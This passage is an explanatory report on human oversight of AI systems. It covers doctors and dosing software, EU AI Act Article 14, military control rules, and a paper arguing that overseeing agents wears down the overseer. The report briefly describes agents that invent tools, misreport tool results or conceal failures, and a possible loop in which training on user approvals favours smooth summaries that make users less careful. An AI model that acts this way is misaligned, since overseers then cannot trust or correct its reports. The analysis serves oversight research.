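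Most of those systems predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reported a new analysis of generative AI, based on almost entirely different studies. Human-AI combinations again beat people alone (g = 0.53, from 420 papers) and again fell short of whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, from 171 effect sizes). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks that loss to −0.20. Stronger models therefore haven't removed the loss, but the estimates are too uncertain to show whether it has grown. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

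Recent medical studies mostly fit this pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which GPT-4 hardly helped physicians. Everett and colleagues later used the same cases with their custom assistant. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues gave 46 physicians dermatology questions and an AI that cited its sources. *RareLens* (2026) tested an AI on rare diseases and counted only cases that the AI or the physicians got right from end to end.

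| Study | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, as reported in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

The AI alone performed best each time, though its lead in Everett and colleagues' trial could be due to chance. Physicians in that trial gained much more from AI than those in Goh and colleagues' trial did on the same cases, which suggests that a good way of working together can close much of the gap with the AI alone.

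The 87.5% for Chanda and colleagues' AI follows from their counts, which also show what the physicians could have added:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

The physicians would have given 644 right answers out of 736 if they had always followed the AI. Their final answers were right in 608 cases, 36 fewer. But they would have reached 692 if they had always known whether to believe the AI or themselves. In the 48 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 31 times. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the AI's citations seemed to support its wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did.

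In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that every hospital draw up such a table from its own cases before adopting a system. The table would show how often the doctors and the AI fail on the same patients, when neither can correct the other. In Chanda and colleagues' study, both were wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been independent. The audit needs many cases, however. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as chance predicts. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000, a size few hospitals could manage.

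People can also contribute without making the final decision in every case. In a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar described 227 radiologists whose accuracy didn't improve on average with AI, because they gave its output too little weight. He proposed that the AI read the cases where it is confident and clinicians read the rest. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* describes research by Zöller and colleagues, who pooled diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases and got better results than either group achieved alone. The physicians' judgement made the pooled diagnoses more accurate even though no physician made the final decision, so the value of doctors' knowledge doesn't by itself justify letting a doctor decide.

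### Reasons to keep the person anyway

An AI's accuracy on test cases may not carry over to real patients. Most studies in which AI matches or beats clinicians use simulated cases and don't establish that it is safe in real care, according to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that OpenAI's o1 model was right for 67% of 76 real emergency patients, compared with 50% to 55% for doctors. But both worked from written notes, and a doctor at the bedside can also see how a patient looks and behaves.

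This reply holds when the person knows something the system can't take into account. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, give the example of NarxCare, which uses purchase records to estimate whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. The records can include painkillers for a pet, which a doctor can ask about. The reply fails if it assumes that people do better whenever a case is unusual. Rare diseases are very unusual cases, and the physicians in the *RareLens* study handled fewer than one in 100 without help.

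An AI's accuracy also can't settle a choice about values. A higher dose of a blood thinner may prevent more strokes but cause more bleeding, and two patients with identical test results may reasonably want different doses. This is a reason to leave the decision with a person, but it supports the patient's say more than the doctor's. It doesn't apply to judging whether an X-ray shows a fracture, or to calculating the dose once the patient has said which risk worries her more.

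Many people would keep a human decision-maker because somebody has to answer for mistakes. It is reasonable to hold the doctor responsible if they had the kidney results, enough time and a working override, and signed anyway. But the best policy for Douer's dairy worker was always to follow the automation, so blaming him when it was wrong would punish him for doing his job well. The people who chose and tested the automation are better placed to answer for its mistakes.

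Finally, deciding for oneself may have value even when the decision is worse. Suppose an AI could predict better than a patient whether she would be glad to have had an operation. She might still want to make the choice herself, since it is her body and she will live with the result. A doctor choosing a patient's dose has no such claim, because a mistake would harm the patient. Doctors may need to work out some doses themselves to keep their skill, but the reason to let them practise is that future patients benefit.

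None of these replies gives the doctor much reason to keep deciding routine doses for patients with stable kidney function, where the system is more accurate than she is. If the patients' preferences are known and the system is still more accurate on the ward, she should probably let it set those doses.

### Handing over as a decision of one's own

Doing so needn't cost the doctor her autonomy. People govern their affairs partly by choosing who will handle them, and Prunkl's account accepts delegation that is voluntary and informed. An arrangement that runs for years needs somewhat more than one informed choice at the start:

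- **Informed:** she knows which doses the system will set, how often it is right for those patients, how often she is, and whose priorities it follows.
- **Revocable:** she can take the doses back. This requires a working control, the time to use it and enough skill to do the job.
- **Renewed:** she decides again at intervals, and whenever the system or its patients change. Carrying on because nobody raised the matter doesn't count.

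If the hospital imposes the system, the handover is the hospital's decision, and nobody should describe it as the doctor's, even if it is a good one.

These conditions can all hold at first and fail within a year. Suppose the doctor hands over the stable patients, nine-tenths of the total, and keeps those whose kidney function is changing. She is initially right about them 85% of the time and the system 77%. With a tenth of her former practice, she falls to 75%. A new comparison would favour handing over these patients too, but only because the first handover made her worse. A hospital that considers only who decides better today could keep handing over decisions until its doctors make none.

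The other threats weaken the conditions in similar ways. A doctor who is always busy never finds time to review the arrangement. If she has lost track of events, she may not notice that the system now doses children. After a year without a visible mistake, she has little reason to ask for new figures. And if the hospital has cut two posts because the system does the work, she still has the authority to take back the dosing decisions but no longer has the staff to do it.

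It would help to put an expiry date on the system's authority to set doses. Before each renewal, the doctor could choose doses for a set of past cases without the system's help and then review its recent failures. The date should fall in a quiet week with extra staff on hand, because if she declines to renew, she will have to take over several hundred doses at once.

### Missing warnings and shifting values

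Buijsman and colleagues explain why people may not notice that such an arrangement has gone wrong. They focus on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular field of skill. This requires the competence to make informed judgements in that field and the ability to form values about the work that are really one's own. A doctor could lose this autonomy in prescribing while running the rest of her life as before.

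Competence includes knowing when to rely on a tool and when to question it. A broken shovel looks and feels broken, and radiologists learn to recognise when an MRI scan has gone wrong because the patient didn't hold their breath. AI output mostly lacks such signs. A wrong dose recommendation looks like a right one, so the doctor has no cue to slow down. Buijsman and colleagues don't think every lost skill matters. A programmer who writes worse code alone may lose nothing important if she writes better code with AI, just as few people miss the mental arithmetic they now leave to calculators. They consider it much more serious to lose control over one's values or the ability to make decisions.

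People's values may shift without anyone noticing. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about social media with an AI assistant biased for or against it. The bias affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't. In a study by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased AI kept making more errors after the researchers took it away.

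A hospital's dosing system might treat bleeding as much worse than a stroke. After a thousand recommendations, the doctor may regard that as ordinary caution and judge the system by a standard she got from it. This is a gap in the case for delegation, because she would still renew the arrangement freely and in good conscience. There is little evidence that this happens, though. The experiments tested people soon after they had used the AI, and Vicente and Matute measured errors rather than values. Trainees also absorb their consultants' priorities without noticing, but consultants differ from one another, while one system could push every doctor in the hospital the same way. To check for such a shift, the hospital could ask its doctors how many bleeds they would accept to prevent one stroke, both before it installs the system and every year afterwards.

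Buijsman and colleagues propose several design patterns:

- **Warnings of failure.** The software could tell the doctor when a patient is very unlike those in its training data, or point out facts it has ignored, such as a vet's prescription.
- **Separate tasks.** In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and one AI read each image independently, and a patient went for further tests if either flagged something. This saved work and found more cancers.
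- **Practice without AI**, above all for people who are still learning.
- **Friction and adaptation.** The system could interrupt the user at chosen points to make her reflect on her values, and adapt to those values instead of pulling her towards its own.

The separate tasks seem the most promising, because the radiologist keeps doing the whole job. But as Buijsman and colleagues describe it, she can't clear a patient the AI has flagged, so she keeps her skill and independent judgement but gives up part of her authority. Adaptation is the riskiest pattern, because a system that learns the doctor's values may come to give her the answers she wants. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that the warnings and friction still need testing.

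### When the human role is only nominal

A hospital that doesn't want to choose between the doctor and the system may let the system decide and have the doctor sign. Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people in such positions become a "moral crumple zone". They have little control over the system but take the blame when it fails, which protects the system much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) draws on her argument and warns that faulty systems can stay in use as a result. If an inquiry concludes that the operator was careless, nobody has much reason to fix the system.

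Elish's description fits the Lion Air pilots well, because nobody had told them that MCAS existed. It fits the Uber operator in Tempe only in part, because her own distraction contributed to the crash. Blaming her alone would not have fixed the car's one-second delay or its disabled emergency braking.

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish a nominal role from a real one by asking whether the person's answer can change the result, other than by stopping the process altogether. If a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject, she is only monitoring it. She has a real say if she chooses among several routes, and a greater say if she works out the journey together with the planner. Chiodo and colleagues expect people in accept-or-reject roles to be especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to say no.

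Such a role can be worse than none. Suppose the system gives 20 of 1,000 patients the wrong dose. A doctor who barely looks corrects 2 of these but changes 5 right doses to wrong ones, so 23 patients get a wrong dose. Patients could still be better off overall if the 2 were tenfold overdoses and the 5 made little difference. But suppose that without her, the hospital would have installed an automatic dose limit that stops 10 of the 20 errors. With her there, the hospital assumes somebody is already checking and doesn't install the limit, so 23 patients get a wrong dose instead of 10.

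The hospital should therefore install the safeguards it would want if nobody signed the doses, then check whether the doctor catches anything those safeguards miss. If she doesn't, and the hospital can't give her the time and information to do better, it should replace her name on the doses with that of whoever approved the system.

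## What do laws and organisations require, and does it work?

A hospital in the European Union may not be allowed to remove the doctor altogether. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The dosing software would probably qualify as a medical device. But the Act doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a nurse who watches the system and can stop it might be enough.

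### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that supplies the system. Under its opening clause, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or tell the deployer, here the hospital, which measures to put in place. The fourth clause then lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

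| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Threat it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | Expertise and situation awareness | Whether she knows her own field and the patient's condition tonight |
| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Trust and bias | Whether being aware of the tendency reduces it |
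| 14(4)(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Expertise | Whether she can tell that a correctly understood output is wrong |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Command | Whether her employer makes overriding costly for her |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Command | What happens to actions it has already completed |

The experiments suggest the clause on over-reliance is weak. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all learned to evaluate a language model's answers critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores.

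The most important omission is time. A vendor could cover everything on the list by supplying a clear manual, a warning about automation bias, a field for a different dose and a stop button. But if the software sends its own dose after 60 seconds and the doctor needs 135, she can't use any of these in time. A regulator could argue that such a system fails the general requirement of effective oversight. Article 26 also requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support", which could be read to include enough time. But neither provision specifies how much time is enough.

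The Act also requires much less of the hospital than of the vendor. Gardhouse and colleagues say that deployers must assign oversight to competent people with suitable training and authority, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks arise, but have no clear duty to carry out the oversight measures that the provider specifies. This may be a little too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, which can include oversight measures. Even so, the hospital's duties would depend on how demanding the vendor made those instructions.

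Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many aren't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them. The Article may not protect a programmer who approves a coding agent's actions all day, for example. Gardhouse and colleagues call its assumptions naive even for the agents it covers, because overseers often can't follow an agent's behaviour as it happens or reverse what it has done.

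The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but on 29 June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to the "Digital Omnibus", which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Nobody can therefore say from experience whether Article 14 works.

### Military rules

The AI Act doesn't cover military systems. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't fix a level of judgment or require a person to approve each attack. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. These requirements overlap with much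 of Article 14 of the AI Act.

The directive requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request the operator's input. This limits how long the weapon can act on an old decision, but it doesn't guarantee the operator time to make a new one. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against very fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review, although their operators are likely to have the least time to step in.

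The NATO research group HFM-330 worked with a description of human control that includes making informed choices "in sufficient time", according to Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for cases in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy but gives them too little time, understanding or power to affect what the system does.

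The group's final report, NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, came out in December 2025. (STO is NATO's Science and Technology Organization.) It identifies 17 potential methods for securing control. As Nordic Defence Sector and GovConExec describe them, they serve three broad purposes:

- **Building control in**, through guidelines for technical design.
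- **Checking whether people have it**, for example by measuring their situation awareness.
- **Preparing the organisation**, through training.

*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) sets out a model that connects these methods. The model links one person and one machine to the organisations and society around them. A training programme can therefore affect control even if it changes nothing on the operator's screen.

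Boardman and McNeish explain that the wider view is useful because, even when nobody can exercise control at the moment of action, a commander can limit where, when and for how long the system operates, and an engineer can build in conditions under which it aborts. Dividing control this way is sensible, but it can involve so many people that no individual makes the decision. NATO's methods are also proposals rather than binding rules. According to NATO STO's summary, an earlier NATO symposium called for robust ways to measure meaningful human control. The research group hopes its 17 methods will form the basis for further work.

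The most detailed practical guide is the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), which researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and elsewhere wrote with input from 49 specialists. It defines human agency as the capacity to understand and foresee what a system will do, to decide on suitable actions "in a timely manner", and to act in a way that can affect the system's use. It lists 54 practices, from setting the system's purpose to retiring it, and for most of them it marks which part of this definition they support.

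A third of these practices belong to the stages before testing and purchase. For example, before anyone builds a system, decision-makers should ask whether routine use could erode people's skills. They should also match the degree of human intervention to the risk, perhaps by requiring people to cross-check outputs or by limiting the overall speed of decisions. A speed limit addresses time pressure directly, but an army may not accept one if its opponent has none. The specialists recommended these practices in surveys, interviews and workshops, and the project did not test whether units that follow them keep more control.

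### Green's criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He argued that most assume people can do things the evidence suggests they can't, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. He also argued that promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and lets vendors and agencies blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

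Both criticisms fit much of the evidence from hospitals and roads. They count against rules that assume human oversight works, but a rule can instead require evidence that it does. Green himself proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that its form of oversight is effective. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead.

For the dosing system, the hospital might have to show that its doctors catch at least 80% of wrong doses under normal workload. If they caught 46 of 50 planted errors, the true rate would probably be above 80%, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 81% to 98%. If they caught only 40, the hospital couldn't show this and would have to improve the working conditions, add another safeguard or do without the system.

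Small hospitals may struggle to run the tests that such a rule requires, doctors who know about a test may be unusually careful, and a software update can make the results out of date. Hospitals may also plant errors that are easy to catch. Even so, a regulator would learn more from a weak test than from a job description that makes a doctor responsible for checking.

### What effective oversight takes

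A rule that requires effective oversight needs an account of what makes oversight effective. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024), as summarised by Chiodo and colleagues, names four conditions: the overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on her own judgement, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight.

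The condition about intentions covers a problem that the six threats to autonomy leave out. A doctor could have plenty of time, knowledge and power and still approve everything because her bonus depends on how many patients she discharges. She would be deciding for herself but not overseeing the system. The list has no separate condition for time, but the other conditions depend on it, since a person who has ten seconds can neither understand a case nor intervene effectively.

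Chiodo and colleagues object that lists like this one are abstract and ignore how a particular system uses a person's input. Their own test, borrowed from the theory of computation, is whether the person's answer can change the result in any way except by stopping the process.

By this test, a stop button like the one Article 14 requires leaves the doctor as a monitor. Letting her override an output can give her a larger role, provided the software uses the dose she enters. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the Act and the EU's data protection law take too simple a view of such arrangements. They also admit that their test is hard to apply, because a company can ask a person a string of pointless questions or build software that ignores the answers. The theory can also treat very different jobs as equivalent. For example, answering 20 yes-or-no questions about a route is formally the same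 as choosing from a list of 1,048,576 routes, but a driver can only do the first.

They also note that lawmakers face a tension, because when a person contributes more often during a decision, it becomes easier to see how the result came about but harder to say who was responsible for it. If the doctor and the system revise a dose ten times between them, the record may show clearly how they reached the final dose but not who was responsible for a mistake in it.

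Their list of ways in which oversight fails helps to assign blame. Its five groups are failures of the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. Too little time to react and too little power are both workflow failures. If the doctor misses a wrong dose because she had 60 seconds, an inquiry should therefore start with whoever set the deadline.

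### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

Rules on oversight generally assume that a competent overseer stays competent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because long use of AI systems wears down the attention, critical judgement and skill that oversight requires. It adds that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes this worse.

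The argument starts with how hard it is to oversee an agent. The user has her own task to finish and must also approve the agent's actions, check its accuracy and foresee the consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than she can read them. Some of this output is unreliable, because agents can invent tools, misreport what a tool returned or conceal failures. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which improving a model's reasoning led it to make more mistakes with tools, so a more capable agent may be harder to check.

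As evidence that people get worse, the paper cites Bainbridge's ironies of automation, reviews linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, and the shortcuts experienced developers take when reviewing an agent's work. It also cites early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions.

This evidence makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it. Most of the research is about AI use in general, and the work on agents mostly describes how people oversee them at one point in time. The evidence on lost skill in colonoscopy is mixed. Lower brain connectivity during a task may mean only that the AI did part of the work. Some of the reports of fading attention come from a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. A better test would randomly assign developers to oversee agents or write code themselves for six months, then compare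 how many planted errors each group finds.

Developers often improve agents using signals such as whether users approved their work. The paper's most original argument is that this could make users less careful. Suppose an agent can describe the same plan in two ways. In 80 cases out of 100, users approve a description that points out three risks, because some of them stop and think, but they approve a smooth summary in 97. Training on approvals would favour the smooth summary, so users would become less careful and their approvals would become an even worse guide. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't report that anyone has measured it.

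### Their proposals, and which ones researchers have tested

The paper proposes that developers deliberately add friction at important moments. The software might ask the user to record her own view first, let her choose when to see the AI's answer, or ask "what evidence would change your mind?" before she approves something risky. To help her regain awareness, it could present a finished unit of work with all its changes marked, so she can judge related actions together. It could also use automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement.

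Deployers would rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks and split long sessions into shifts. They would also train people to notice when their attention is fading and have them regularly do the work without AI. Nobody would oversee a system if they benefited from approving its output. Managers would remove targets that reward volume, such as the software company's target for engineers to double their merged pull requests.

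Both could monitor the quality of oversight. Two of the proposed measures are new. One tracks whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether an agent's style changes as its user tires, for instance by becoming more confident or easier to skim. According to the paper, employers could misuse such monitoring as surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well.

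Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, but other researchers have tested some of these ideas:

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Record your own answer first | Helped trainee teachers resist misleading advice; made little difference to radiologists, and physicians did no better with it |
| Wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it | Reduced over-reliance in an experiment with 199 people, who disliked the most effective designs |
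| Approve risky actions one at a time | Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's requests, though nobody knows how many they should refuse |
| Training in critical evaluation | Flawed advice still lowered trained physicians' scores; the trial had no untrained group for comparison |
| Planted errors | Work well as a research tool; it is unclear whether routine use reduces mistakes |
| Regular practice without AI | Untested as a remedy; the Polish doctors' unaided results fell despite frequent work without AI |
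| Rotation, breaks and shifts | The paper reports no trial with people who oversee AI agents |
| Tracking requests for evidence, or changes in an agent's style | New and untested |

The paper recommends combining several of these measures but gives no evidence on how they work together. Too much friction could itself tire people out. If a user handles 40 requests an hour and has to spend 30 seconds on a reflective question each time, the questions take up 20 minutes of each hour.

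Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These points are reasonable but don't rule out adaptation. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often, which may be a better way to supervise an agent.

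Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. In its most convincing reply, the paper partly agrees but points out that a tired person won't read a better log and that no interface can correct a manager's targets.

The third objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if tired people supply the preferences. They don't address the narrower case of a system that is measurably better than its overseer at one well-defined task. For example, keeping a person alert enough to check routine doses is of little use if her corrections make the doses worse.

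### Who can act on what

| Threat | The person | The employer | The developer | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Reports when she can't check everything | Provides staff for the measured review time | Makes deadlines adjustable | Requires proof that reviewers have enough time |
| Expertise | Practises without AI | Protects practice time and tests skills | Discloses where the system fails | Requires failure rates for each type of case |
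| Situation awareness | Checks the current facts before approving | Limits how many cases or systems she watches | Shows recent changes and forecasts | Requires logs of what the overseer could see |
| Trust | Compares her record with the system's | Collects outcomes and gives her both records | Reports accuracy for each type of case | Has outsiders check the vendor's claims |
| Bias | Writes down her own answer first | Keeps one reviewer away from the AI's output | Hides her answer from the model until it has given its own | Requires tests with wrong advice and omissions |
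| Command | Uses the override and reports failures | Runs drills and doesn't punish overrides | Builds a stop function that works without the model's cooperation | Requires tests that orders take effect |

The individual user can do the least. The doctor can write down her own dose first, but she can't lengthen the veto window, hire a colleague or repair the override. Someone who uses an agent at home has no employer to help either, so she depends almost entirely on the developer's default settings.

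The employer can do the most to reduce time pressure, but also has the strongest reason not to. If a hospital's system issues 400 recommendations a day and each takes 135 seconds to review properly, review takes 15 hours of doctors' time a day. The hospital pays for those hours, while most of the benefit goes to patients who will never know a doctor corrected their dose. Some hospitals will pay anyway, but others will only do so if a regulator checks.

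Under current EU rules, the vendor and the hospital could each blame the other for a 60-second review window. The vendor could argue that the hospital could have changed the setting, and the hospital could argue that the vendor chose it. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the vendor to measure how long a proper review takes and state that time in its instructions, and by requiring the hospital to keep records showing whether its doctors had that long.
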